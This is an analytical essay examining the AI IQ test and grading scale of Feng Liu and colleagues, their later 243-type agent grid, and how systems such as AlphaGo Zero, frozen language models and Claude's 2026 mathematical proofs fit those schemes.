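Some of the press misread the scale. Synced's *Google AI Assistant Smartest in Human IQ Tests* (2017) compared Google's score of 47.28 with the usual adult range of 85 to 115. That range comes from the ordinary human IQ scale, where the average is set at 100. On the AI IQ scale, an 18-year-old scores 97 out of 100, so a machine could outscore an 18-year-old by at most three points.

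### Why a score cannot determine a grade

Liu and colleagues wrote the grade K as a function of the score Q, K = χ(Q), so two systems with the same score must get the same grade. But the conditions in the table of grades also depend on whether creation is zero, so two systems with the same score can get different grades.

Suppose that system A gets full marks for input, mastery and output and nothing for creation. Its score is 10 + 15 + 10 = 35. System B gets half marks on those three abilities, which gives it 17.5 points, and about 27 out of 100 on creation, which adds another 17.5 for the same total. The marking scheme allows exactly this result, since B could answer two of the four ordering questions and five of the 20 others under creation. If both systems have growing stores and share their knowledge, A belongs in grade 4 and B in grade 5, so the grade cannot be calculated from the total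 score alone.

A system with a lower score can also get a higher grade. A third system could accept and produce only text (6 points), translate one word (0.75) and solve one odd-one-out problem (3). It would have 9.75 points and some ability in creation, so the formula for grade 5 would rank it above system A, which has more than three times its score.

The score omits two other conditions. A single test can show how much a system knows but not whether its knowledge is growing, and no subtest measures whether it can share knowledge with another machine. An offline encyclopedia that nobody can update and an offline computer that accepts new data could give identical answers on the day of the test, though the encyclopedia is in grade 2 and the computer in grade 3. Reporting four scores instead of one total would show which systems create, but it would not distinguish the encyclopedia from the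 computer.

### Google's 47.28 points

A more practical problem is that the 2016 scores seem to conflict with the grades. Under the December 2015 weights, a system that creates nothing can't score above 35. Google scored 47.28, so at least 12.28 of its points would have come from creation, as would at least 2.2 of Duer's. Yet the paper that published these scores put Google Brain and ordinary websites in grade 4, where creation is zero.

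One possible explanation is that the weights had changed by 2016, though Liu and colleagues did not publish the 2016 weights. If every subtest score is a multiple of 25 and every weight is a whole percentage, every total must be a multiple of 0.25. All the 2014 totals are, but of the seven machine scores from 2016, only Sogou's 32.25 is. So the weights, the marking or both must have changed, or the published figures are averages over several sittings.

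The authors also moved subtests from one ability to another, which changes how far a system can get without creating:

| Version of the scale | Putting in order | Odd one out | Highest score without creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Mastery | Creation | 40 |
| December 2015 | Creation | Creation | 35 |
| December 2017, with the 2015 subtests and weights | Mastery | Mastery | 52 |

Google must have earned points for creation to reach its score under both 2015 versions, but not under the December 2017 grouping. Whether Google had begun to create might therefore depend on whether picking out a tree from among four animals is classed as creation or knowledge.

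If the weights stayed the same, Google earned points for creation and belongs above grade 4. If they changed, the machines' 2016 scores and the humans' 2014 scores come from different tests, and the table should not rank them together.

The creation questions also may not test creation as the authors define it. Their 2015 definition requires a result that is not already part of shared knowledge. The subtests other than storytelling carry 53 of the 65 points, and nearly all their questions have an answer that the examiner already knows. A correct answer to the umbrella question is a sensible inference, but it adds nothing to human knowledge. Storytelling fits this requirement better, but the marking rule awards points for matching the answer, and a story has no set answer.

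### General, service and value IQ

In December 2017 Liu and colleagues divided the AI IQ into three scores for different purposes:

- General IQ is the original score under a new name. It treats people, animals and machines as equals and addresses the question of whether AI can surpass human intelligence.
- Service IQ rates a product by how well it serves people. It is also a weighted sum, with subtests for such things as recognizing the owner, connecting to other devices, fending off viruses and warning the user of danger.
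- Value IQ is the service IQ divided by the product's price and multiplied by 100.

The enlarged general scale has 27 subtests, up from 15. The new ones include recognizing emotions, telling friends from enemies, defining a goal, moving to a given place and changing the physical world. Another is titled as the ability to hide one's intentions, but its description is about seeing through someone else's disguise, which is a different skill. The weight column is empty, so nobody can calculate a general IQ from the published scale.

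The division between general and service IQ reflects the fact that one number can't serve every purpose. A smart speaker that doesn't write stories may still be an excellent speaker. But Liu and colleagues included respect for law and ethics in the service IQ and explicitly excluded it from the general IQ. A system's general IQ, the score intended for the debate about the AI threat, is therefore the same whether or not the system respects any law. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) similarly gives language models separate quotients for general intelligence, professional expertise and alignment, and calls the last one the emotional quotient.

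Value IQ has simpler defects. A speaker with a service IQ of 60 and a price of $300 has a value IQ of 20, but pricing the same speaker in yuan makes its value IQ much lower. A poor product with a service IQ of 10 and a price of $20 scores higher, at 50. The formula divides by zero for free products, so it cannot rate the search engines that the project began with.

### The human baseline and the weights

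The number of people the human scores represent is unclear. In April 2015 Liu and Shi reported testing 150 people, 50 at each age, but the heading of their results table mentions twenty children. In December they referred to "three human subjects". Slate's *It Still Doesn’t Really Matter What A.I. Can Score on IQ Tests* (2017) described the human scores as averages.

The numbers look more like the marks of three individuals. Every human subtest score is a multiple of 25, as it must be when one person answers four questions. An average over 50 people would almost never be a multiple of 25, let alone in all 27 subtest results. (A median could be, but the papers don't mention medians.) The totals for ages 6 and 18 are also identical in Liu's slides and in the later, supposedly larger run. The total for age 12 fell from 85.25 to 84.5, and that difference of 0.75 is exactly the value of one translation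 question for one candidate.

If there was only one person at each age, a different six-year-old might have scored 40 or 70, and Google's standing in 2016 would have been very different. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) says psychologists normally try a test on a sample that represents the people it is for, and check that different versions give consistent results and that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. The later AI IQ test draws four questions from each set of 40, so every draw is a different version, but its authors report no check on whether a system would get a similar score from another draw. A single question under creation is usually worth 3 points, and only 4.5 points separated the first and fourth search engines in 2014.

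The weights matter even more. Liu and Shi's best-known finding, that Google scored less than half as high as a six-year-old, depends on giving creation 65% of the weight. If the four abilities counted equally, the same answers would give Google a 2014 score of 55 and the six-year-old 67.5, so Google would have about four-fifths of the child's score. The experts may have had good reasons for choosing 65%, but the papers don't give them. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose their weights by judgment, though they explain some of them. For example, they give visual working memory more weight than textual working memory, partly because their reading questions already test textual working memory.

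Liu and Shi also published relative scores, which should show how far each test taker is from the average:

relative IQ = 100 + (absolute IQ − average) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. Ordinary IQ tests multiply the last term by 15, but this formula doesn't, so all 53 results fall between 99.46 and 104.85. Because the average covers 50 search engines and three human entries, the relative score depends heavily on which engines the team included. The 18-year-old's relative score was 101.92 in the run with seven engines and 104.85 in the run with 50, though the absolute score was 97 in both.

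Some of the published figures don't follow the formula. Equal gaps in absolute score should produce equal gaps in relative score. The 12-year-old is 29 points above the six-year-old, who is 29 points above Google, but the relative scores differ by 1.72 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second. By the formula, Google should have about 100.7, but the table gives it 102.13. Baidu, so.com and Sogou are also too high, while the other 46 engines fit. The error doesn't affect the absolute scores or the ranking, but it makes the four leading engines look much closer to a child's score than they were.

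### Whether one test can serve every kind of system

Liu and Shi had a reasonable case for attempting an AI IQ test. Human IQ tests didn't suit the machines of 2014, which could hardly attempt tasks that require handling objects, and a yearly comparison needs questions that both people and machines can take. Liu and colleagues added that companies could use the test to follow the progress of competing products. A rough measure would do for these purposes as long as it stayed the same from year to year. The AI IQ did not stay the same for long, but that was a fault in how the researchers ran the project and doesn't refute the idea.

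Pei Wang, an AI researcher who develops a reasoning system called NARS, objects to the idea itself in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) because people mean different things by intelligence. Some AI projects try to copy the structure of the brain or human behavior, while others aim for the ability to solve hard problems, a list of mental functions, or a general principle such as rationality. Each aim needs its own measure. If one team builds a faithful model of the brain and another builds a chess champion, nobody can say which system is more intelligent without first choosing a definition. The AI IQ fits best with the approach based on a list of functions, and its results would mean little to researchers who reject that list.

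Wang also distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire it. S(t) is how well a system solves problems at time t, and S′(t) is the rate at which this improves. A conventional program may have a high S, but its S′ is zero because it works the same way on every run. Wang regards S′ as closer to what people mean by intelligence. The original human IQ divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age, so it compared what the child had learned with the time available for learning. By that measure, an average 6-year-old and an average 12-year-old both score 100. The AI IQ gives them 55.5 and 84.5 because it measures S at the time of testing. The rise in Google's score between 2014 and 2016 doesn't measure S′ either, because its engineers kept changing the product in between.

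This is a strong argument against calling the score an intelligence quotient but a weaker one against collecting it, because someone worried about what a machine might do this year needs to know its present skills, however it acquired them. Wang accepts comparisons of skill on particular tasks, and even comparisons of intelligence between people and machines that adapt in similar ways, but rejects the idea that a single fixed test can measure the intelligence of every kind of system.

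### Human IQ tests for language models

Researchers have gone back to using human tests because language models can now take many of the ones that search engines could not. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero doesn't mean that the robot is dead.

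Their technical objection concerns measurement invariance. A test has this property if people and machines with the same amount of the trait being measured are equally likely to give each answer. In symbols, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, y for a given amount of it and g for the group. Without invariance, equal scores need not mean equal intelligence. The 2014 AI IQ results give some reason to doubt that the test is invariant. In the human results, no subtest score falls from one age to the next, so better calculation goes with better puzzle-solving. Google, however, had full marks in calculation and zero on every puzzle. The human results cover only three ages, far too few to prove anything, but a good calculation score seems to have meant something different for Google than for a child.

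Memorization is another problem. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that human intelligence tests are not valid for machines, because the training data include many similar tests and much of the material they are based on.

The most detailed recent results come from Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, parts of the Wechsler test for adults, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. The models mostly scored at or above the 98th percentile of people in verbal comprehension and working memory. In perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures and patterns, five of the six scored below the 1st percentile and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 10th. *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025) reports a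 much better result for GPT-4o, nine correct answers out of ten on Wechsler-type questions. But ten questions are too few to reveal a weakness in one area, and an AI IQ subtest has only four questions.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote 428 new questions, some far too hard for people, and tested models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The odds of a correct answer were more than 50 times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Memorized answers can't easily explain such a gain on new questions, although familiarity with similar puzzles may have helped. But progress was uneven. Two sets of algebra puzzles used the same mathematics, but one described shapes on balanced scales in words and the other showed them in pictures. The Gemini models came close to mastering the written puzzles and improved much more slowly on the picture puzzles, so a combined algebra score would depend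 on the share of picture puzzles in the test.

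## How later AI systems fit the grades

Liu and colleagues denied that AlphaGo was creative because people had trained it on large amounts of data and because it played by rules that people had set. Four months after their paper came out, Google DeepMind presented a successor to which the first reason no longer applied.

### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go but no human games. Its neural network started with no knowledge of how to play well and learned from games against itself, millions of them according to KDnuggets' *AlphaGo Zero* (2017). In each round, the network guided a search through possible continuations, and the search chose the moves. Training then adjusted the network to predict both those moves and the winner of the game. Looking ahead usually improves on a first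 guess, so learning to predict the search's choices made the network stronger. The stronger network then guided the search better, which improved the play in the next games.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that the new program trained for three days, came up with new moves, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

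Liu and colleagues had named the condition under which they might accept that AlphaGo innovates. AlphaGo Zero meets most of it:

| Part of the condition | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|
| People give no help | No human games or advice on play, but people wrote and ran the learning program |
| It obtains Go data on its own initiative | It generated all its data, once engineers had started it |
| It programs itself | It changed its network's weights, but not the procedure for changing them |
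| It simulates contests and learns from them | Yes |
| It wins real contests | It won 100 out of 100 against the earlier champion program |

Self-programming is the clearest failure. The authors' second reason also still applies, as it would to any program.

If an assessor decides that AlphaGo Zero creates, its grade depends on whether it also shares knowledge, because it already has input, output and, during training, a growing store of knowledge. If it doesn't share, as the authors suspected of AlphaGo, no row in the table fits it. Treating the conditions as minimum requirements would then put it in grade 3, the same grade as the version of AlphaGo it beat 100 to 0. If it does share, it is in grade 5. The authors' revised scale of December 2017 counts professional play as mastery, so assessors no longer have to decide whether a game-playing program creates, though they still have to decide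 this for other systems.

AlphaGo Zero's store grew only during training. A copy that plays with learning switched off has a fixed store, and most language models also have a fixed store when in use.

### A frozen model has no row in the table

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and then the developer freezes the model and puts it into service, as the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Puede una inteligencia artificial reescribirse a sí misma?* (2026) explains. After that, users can change only what they tell the model. A lasting improvement in the model itself normally takes another round of training.

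In the terms of the 2017 table, a frozen model has input, output and a large but fixed amount of knowledge. If it ever produces new knowledge, its creation is also above zero. Liu and colleagues considered this combination, a system with "knowledge creation or innovation ability but a static database", and wrote that it cannot be found in reality. That was a reasonable guess in 2017, because the creators they had in mind were people and some other living things, which all keep learning while they create.

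The scale's rules lead to three different results for a frozen model that creates. It has no grade in the table, but it belongs in grade 0, below the stone, according to the text. It stops at the third of the five questions, which puts it in grade 2, the same grade as the old washing machine.

### Where the system ends

A system's grade depends on how much of the product the assessor counts. A defender of the scale could fairly object to grading a bare set of weights, since people use a product that may keep notes, search the web and receive a new model every few months. The following table assumes that the model creates and that other systems can draw on its knowledge over a network.

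| What counts as the system | Does the store grow? | Grade by the 2017 table |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | No | None |
| The weights and the current conversation | Yes, until the conversation ends | 5, then none |
| The weights and files that the model keeps between conversations | Yes | 5 |
| The weights and the web | Yes, though other people write most of it | 5 |
| The weights and the developer's retraining | Yes, with each new version | 5 |

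The paper's examples support the wider boundaries. Its expanded design includes an external knowledge store or cloud storage, which is a precedent for counting memory files, and perhaps the web, as part of the system. The paper puts mobile phones in grade 3 because owners can upgrade the operating system, for example from Android 1.0 to 5.0, and it credits AlphaGo with the improvements that Google's engineers made between matches. By that standard, a developer's retraining counts as growth.

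But they judged the washing machine differently, by what one machine does between purchase and breakdown. Its manufacturer may bring out a better model every year, but that doesn't raise the grade of a machine already sold. A language model could be judged either way. An upgraded phone is still the same phone, whereas retraining a language model produces a new set of weights, and the developer may keep the old set in service beside it. Whether the old model has improved or a different one has replaced it depends partly on what the company calls them.

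Counting the web as part of a system's store makes it easier to show that the store grows but harder to show that the system creates. Under the 2015 definition, a system creates only what it doesn't already hold. A model that works out an obscure theorem for itself therefore hasn't created it if someone once posted it online.

In a project from August 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reports that this took 11 days and that Claude worked largely autonomously. The system stored each theorem in what Anthropic calls a "shared dependency graph" and added its proof once it had accepted one. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems. The graph could grow without any change to the model's weights. If the graph counts as part of the store, the store grew every day; otherwise it may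 not have grown at all.

A system's grade depends on where its boundary is drawn, because two of the conditions, a growing store and sharing, depend on what surrounds the model. A developer could take a frozen model that creates and attach an empty file that the model can write to and other programs can read. The product would then move from no grade to grade 5, even though the file was still empty and the product's answers had not changed.

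For anyone worried about what an AI system might do, I think it makes sense to grade the product as people run it, including its files and tools. This at least makes the grades consistent. It also means that a grade describes a particular installation, so two customers with the same model can have systems in different grades because one turned off the memory.

### A model that edits its own weights

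Frozen models may prove temporary. Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes an experiment from November 2026 in which researchers from six American universities gave a 27-billion-parameter language model from the Qwen3.5 family access to its own weights and to its marked answers to practice mathematics problems. The model could write code that read and changed its weights, and could compare the edited version with the original.

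The model found that many of its failures came from running out of space while it was still reasoning, sometimes repetitively. Nearly all the answers it finished were right. The most successful edit raised one setting by 0.5 in each of 48 layers, so that fewer answers were cut off. Accuracy on 490 problems that the model had never seen rose from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on held-back problems, the model withdrew its changes. Smaller models of 4 and 9 billion parameters also tested their edits but did not act on the results, and their edits damaged them.

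This comes closer than AlphaGo Zero to the self-programming that Liu and colleagues wanted, although people supplied the access and the problems. It is less clear whether the store grew. The edit changed how well the model used its parameters but not how many it had. Ordinary training also overwrites parameter values in a network of constant size, and a network can lose old skills as it gains new ones. The condition that α increases with time suits a database, where someone can count the entries, but an assessor of a neural network would first have to decide what to count.

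### The proofs of late 2026

The argument so far depends on the assumption that AI systems can create. The strongest evidence that they can comes from mathematics, where computers can check whether a result is true.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified on the Lean community blog that both the statement and the proof are correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that separate checks of all 175,187 files found no errors.

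The invariant subspace problem is about linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. With complex numbers and finitely many dimensions, every such rule maps some line into itself. The analogous question for a separable Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, was whether every bounded operator (one that can't stretch vectors by more than a fixed factor) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space.

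The answer is no. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the operator is a limit of simpler ones built from finite-dimensional spaces of growing size, and the proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that an invariant subspace exists (*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). Go Check Yourself ran the Lean version through three separate proof checkers and confirmed that its formal statement matches the Hilbert-space problem (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

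### Whether any reading of creation excludes them

Both results meet the 2015 definition, which requires a true result absent from the shared stock of knowledge. The proof checkers confirm that both are true. As for novelty, Per Enflo and Charles Neville each circulated a paper in 2023 claiming the opposite of what Claude proved about invariant subspaces, namely that every operator on a separable Hilbert space has a nontrivial one.

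A rival proof complicates the Riemann case. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) mentions a proof of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Masullo himself says the manuscript has a number of problems and is far from ready. It would be hard to argue that an unfinished draft had already made the theorem part of shared knowledge.

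A stricter reading starts from the knowledge-management scheme behind the model, in which information becomes knowledge only once people have absorbed it. The Riemann proof is perhaps not yet knowledge in this sense, because nobody can read its 17 million lines and it was still hard to follow days after its release. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but its second version reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't prove any of them outright. This reading doesn't exclude the five-page paper on invariant subspaces, which Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed and which the mathematician Cătălin Badea has explained step by step. Liu and Shi also dropped the distinction between information and knowledge in their own model.

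Grade 5 also requires a creator to recognize the value of its innovation to people. Behavior is the only available evidence of this, and there is a little of it. Anthropic reports that after an earlier result on the zeta function in August 2026, Claude volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. This doesn't prove that Claude understood why anyone would care, but examiners of human candidates rely on similar evidence.

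The best reply is that people chose the problems and guided the work. The fifth question requires a system to "take the initiative", and Claude did not initiate the Riemann proof. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes a collaboration. Alpöge wanted to combine two different ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and steered the search to a comparable situation in the real problem. Then, in Alpöge's words, "Claude began to leave me in awe". The argument needed a chain of constructions known as theta lifts, and Claude proposed the length of the chain, √X for a sum of length X. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November, so the work also built on another company's mathematics. The Lean community's statement calls the Riemann proof "Alpöge's proof".

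I think this reply rebuts the claim that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, but it is weaker against the claim that Claude created something. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. According to Alpöge, some of the decisive steps toward a proof came from Claude.

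The reply is also weaker for the other results. An internal research model obtained the invariant subspace proof on 14 November, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and worked with Claude on the wording. The model had help from a construction it read on 5 November in an OpenAI paper on hyperinvariant subspaces, which are preserved by every operator that commutes with the given one. Ruling those out is a weaker result, because an operator without them can still have ordinary invariant subspaces. OpenAI's construction kept its building blocks apart, while Claude linked copies of the same block through small disturbances. Much human mathematics is also done by adapting a method from someone else's paper to solve a harder problem.

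In the August case, nobody had chosen the problem that Claude solved. Anthropic had asked for progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed at that, but raised a lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic called the result an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution, but acknowledged significant progress on the related problem.

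A doctoral student often gets both the problem and the strategy from a supervisor, yet the university requires an original contribution and accepts the thesis as one. If creation requires choosing the problem, many theses involve no creation. Initiative is a separate property from creation, and a grade that requires both can't show which one a system lacks. Initiative still matters, particularly for judging whether AI is dangerous, because a system that sets its own goals poses a different kind of risk from one that waits for requests.

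The only reading that still excludes all these results is that a mechanical process can't create, and no evidence about AI systems can support or refute it.

### Crowding at grade 5

If AI systems can reach grade 5, a great many do, because any amount of creation above zero is enough. If a system's boundary includes its memory files and network connection, a low-cost assistant that has had one small original idea meets the condition as fully as the system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The Qwen model, which still failed more than a third of its test problems after editing itself, qualifies equally if its edits count as growth and others can share the result. A six-year-old child and humanity as a whole also belong in grade 5.

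The grade hides differences in what systems can do, as well as in how well they do it. Williams raises the possibility that AI models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, which many people can do without being able to solve such problems.

The scale also hides change within a grade. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Williams describes as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. In October it released 706 significant results at once, and the Riemann proof followed in November. If the May result counts as creation, all of these results fall within grade 5, and a yearly chart of grades would show no change.

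The only grade above 5 is grade 6, where every ability approaches infinity. A system ten or even a thousand times as productive as all living mathematicians would therefore still be in grade 5. If the machines' curve crossed the human one, the scale could not show it, because both would now be in the same grade.

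## The authors' replacement: five functions and 243 types

Feng Liu's later papers drop the single sequence of grades. The change began in 2020, when Liu and Shi described two limiting cases of an "agent", their word for any system. The first, later named the Alpha agent, has none of the abilities in their model, and the second, the Omega agent, has all of them without limit. Every other system lies between the two, with one force pulling it toward Alpha and an opposing force pulling it toward Omega.

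The two limits are close to the stone and the god in the 2017 table. An early formulation set the Omega agent's creation to zero, which removed the contradiction between omniscience and creation in grade 6, but the later papers set it to infinity again.

*From Observer to Agent* (December 2024) adds a fifth ability, control, which coordinates the other four (input, output, storage and creation) to reach a goal. This partly makes up for the lack of purpose in the standard intelligence model.

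In June 2025 Liu's group posted a longer version, *Generalized Agent Theory from First Principles*, which no longer uses sharing to classify a single system. It treats communication as a relation between two agents that can run in both directions, in one or in neither. A person's type therefore doesn't depend on whether networks exist.

The same paper turns the two forces into fields. The Alpha field is the sum of everything that reduces an agent's abilities, such as forgetting and damage, and the Omega field is the sum of everything that increases them, such as learning. An agent moves in the direction of the stronger field. But the paper defines the fields by their effects and gives no way to calculate them in advance, so any gain or loss of ability would fit the theory.

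The group also applies the model to physics. It attributes the differences between classical mechanics, relativity and quantum mechanics to the abilities each theory assumes its observer has. *Agent* (2025) treats the universe as an evolving agent, and *From Physical Observer to Agent* (August 2026) argues that the observer in physics and the agent in AI have the same structure.

### The argument for exactly five functions

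In *The Minimal Complete Architecture of Agents*, Liu, Liu and Lv (2026) kept the five abilities but called them functions, and renamed storage to memory and creation to generation. They argue that the list is complete by following one piece of information through a system. It can enter or leave the system, which gives input and output. Inside, the system can keep the information or lose it, which gives memory, and can add new information or not, which gives generation. These four processes can run with or without regulation, which gives control.

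They also argue that the list has no unnecessary functions, and for each function they describe a system that lacks it. In the formulas below, Ω is the set of states the environment can be in, S is the set of states the system's store can be in, and T stands for transient signals, which are lost unless memory stores them.

| Function | Formula | What it does | Example without it |
|---|---|---|---|
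| Input (I) | Ω → T | Turns the state of the environment into a signal | A clock that nobody can set |
| Output (O) | S × Ω → Ω | Uses the stored state to change the environment | A patient with locked-in syndrome |
| Memory (M) | T × S → S | Writes a signal into the store | A simple thermostat |
| Generation (G) | S → T | Derives something new from the store | A tape recorder |
| Control (C) | S × {I, O, M, G} → settings | Sets when and how strongly the other four work | A phonograph with a fixed volume |

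The argument for completeness depends on which questions the authors chose. Any set of yes-or-no questions sorts every possible system, so adding the question of whether a system can copy itself would produce a sixth function and an equally exhaustive list. Liu and colleagues concede part of this by calling the architecture an axiom, which follows only if one accepts that agents are open systems that process information.

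As further support, the authors express 19 concepts from AI and psychology in terms of the five functions. Perception is input alone, for example, and learning uses all five. But computation, reasoning, abstraction, planning and alignment all have the same formula, control acting on memory and generation. The authors reply that subdividing the functions would separate these concepts. That may be true, but the five functions by themselves can't distinguish adding two numbers from planning a journey.

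The formulas also conflict with the claim that the functions are independent. Output, generation and control all read from the store, and only memory can put a signal there. A thermostat without memory could sense the temperature, but the reading could never reach the part that switches the heater. If a system without memory has an empty store, it can't have output, generation or control either. This leaves only 18 of the 32 possible combinations of the five functions and rules out the paper's own thermostat example.

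### Where things fall in the grid

The grid gives each function one of three values: 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is finite and 2 if it is infinite. Five functions with three values each make 3⁵ = 243 types. The authors write a type as ⟨C, G, M, O, I⟩ and number it by

N = 1 + 81C + 27G + 9M + 3O + I.

A human has a finite amount of everything, so N = 1 + 81 + 27 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 122. Liu and colleagues place other systems as follows:

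| No. | ⟨C, G, M, O, I⟩ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⟨0,0,0,0,0⟩ | The Alpha agent, such as an inert gas atom in a vacuum |
| 5 | ⟨0,0,0,1,1⟩ | Thermostat |
| 11 | ⟨0,0,1,0,1⟩ | Disk that accepts data but can't return it |
| 95 | ⟨1,0,1,1,1⟩ | Arithmetic calculator |
| 118 | ⟨1,1,1,0,0⟩ | A "lonely thinker", cut off from the world |
| 119 | ⟨1,1,1,0,1⟩ | Patient with locked-in syndrome |
| 122 | ⟨1,1,1,1,1⟩ | Bacteria, humans, computers, robots, language models |
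| 237 | ⟨2,2,2,0,2⟩ | Laplace's demon, which knows the state of every particle but can't act |
| 243 | ⟨2,2,2,2,2⟩ | The Omega agent |

The new grid fixes several faults of the 2017 table. It puts the system with no abilities at the bottom. It has a place for every combination of functions, including a system that can create but not remember, which the old table left out. A language model with frozen weights also fits, because the grid doesn't classify systems by whether their store grows, and the authors count keeping track of a conversation as memory.

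Some placements break the grid's own rules. A value of 0 means a function is completely absent, but the authors note that their locked-in patient can blink. Blinking is a small output, so the patient belongs at No. 122. The June 2025 version misplaced the omniscient agent at No. 241, or ⟨2,2,2,2,0⟩, which in the stated order of functions describes an agent that can't take anything in but has unlimited power to act. The 2026 paper corrects this to No. 237.

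Of the 243 types, 211 have at least one infinite ability. Without infinities, each function is either present or absent, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 types. The authors accept that the other 211 can't exist, because physical law keeps every ability finite. They can name a counterpart in physics or philosophy for only three of them: the Omega agent and two idealized observers.

Liu and colleagues compare the empty places in the grid to the gaps in Mendeleev's periodic table, which led to the prediction of gallium and germanium. Mendeleev also predicted the properties of the missing elements, so chemists could look for them. The grid, however, gives no information about an empty type beyond the five digits that define it, and researchers have nothing to look for in the case of 211 types.

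Nearly all the real systems that interest people fall into one type, No. 122, which covers any system with at least a little of every function. Bacteria and mathematicians both belong there, as does, probably, a washing machine that calculates and displays the minutes left in its cycle. The 2017 scale put that machine, a website and the website's readers in different grades. Very different systems began to share a grade only at grade 5 of that scale, whereas in the grid even household appliances share a type with people.

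### What counts as generation

Language models reached No. 122 partly because the definition of creation changed. The group's papers have drawn the line around it in three different places since 2024:

| Paper | Where reasoning belongs | Where computation belongs |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Creation | Storage |
| June 2025 | Storage | Storage |
| January 2026 | Generation, with memory and control | Generation, with memory and control |

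The June 2025 version, *Generalized Agent Theory from First Principles*, is the strictest. It requires creation to involve "genuine novelty", meaning new elements or rules that do not follow directly from what the system already holds. A typical computer therefore lacks the creation function and is classified as ⟨1,0,1,1,1⟩, or No. 95. The paper treats language models in much the same way, attributing their seemingly original answers mainly to the processing of stored data.

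Less than eight months later, Liu and colleagues adopted what they call "pan-Generation". Under this definition, a system generates whenever a process adds to its set of information elements, whether by random sampling, deterministic computation or complex reasoning. If the set stays the same or shrinks, the operation counts as memory. Computers and language models now count as generating because the definition changed, not because they improved.

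The 2017 paper used a program that multiplies random numbers to show that AlphaGo was not creative. That program also counts as generating, because each product is an element it didn't hold before. AlphaGo counts for the same reason, as does nearly anything that calculates.

The calculator at No. 95 seems to be left over from the older definition. The authors say it can calculate but lacks generation, although their list of concepts describes computation as a transformation "generating new information". They also write that a system without generation becomes a "deterministic mapper", which is hard to reconcile with counting deterministic computation as generation.

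The new test is still an improvement in one respect, because an assessor can apply it by comparing a system's contents before and after a process, without knowing everything that humanity has ever recorded or deciding what is mechanical. The result is unclear in one case, when a program replaces a stored 7 with its square, 49. The set then has a new element but is no larger, and the authors define generation in one place by new elements and in another by growth.

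The drawback is that passing the test shows very little. The original project relied on creation to separate people from machines, but both working out a sum and proving the Riemann hypothesis count as generation. Deciding whether a system has discovered something still requires asking whether the result is true, new and important, which the grid doesn't record.

### Most types have no order

One type clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on every function and higher on one or more. A thermostat can act and the write-only disk can't, but only the disk can remember, so neither outranks the other. The same is true of 21,870 (74%) of the 29,403 pairs that the 243 types can form. Among the 32 types without infinities, the share is 57%.

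The 243 types describe how abilities differ better than a forced sequence does, and they avoid the old scale's ranking of a website above AlphaGo. The numbers from 1 to 243 are best read as labels for the types. They would be absurd as a ranking, because No. 82, which has only a finite amount of control, would rank above No. 81, which has infinite generation, memory, output and input but no control.

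Liu's group kept the option of a single score. *Generalized Agent Theory from First Principles* suggests a weighted sum of the five abilities, for example 25% each for control and creation, 20% for storage, and 15% each for input and output. These weights are only illustrative, but creation's share has fallen from 65% in the AI IQ to 25% without any new evidence about how much creation matters.

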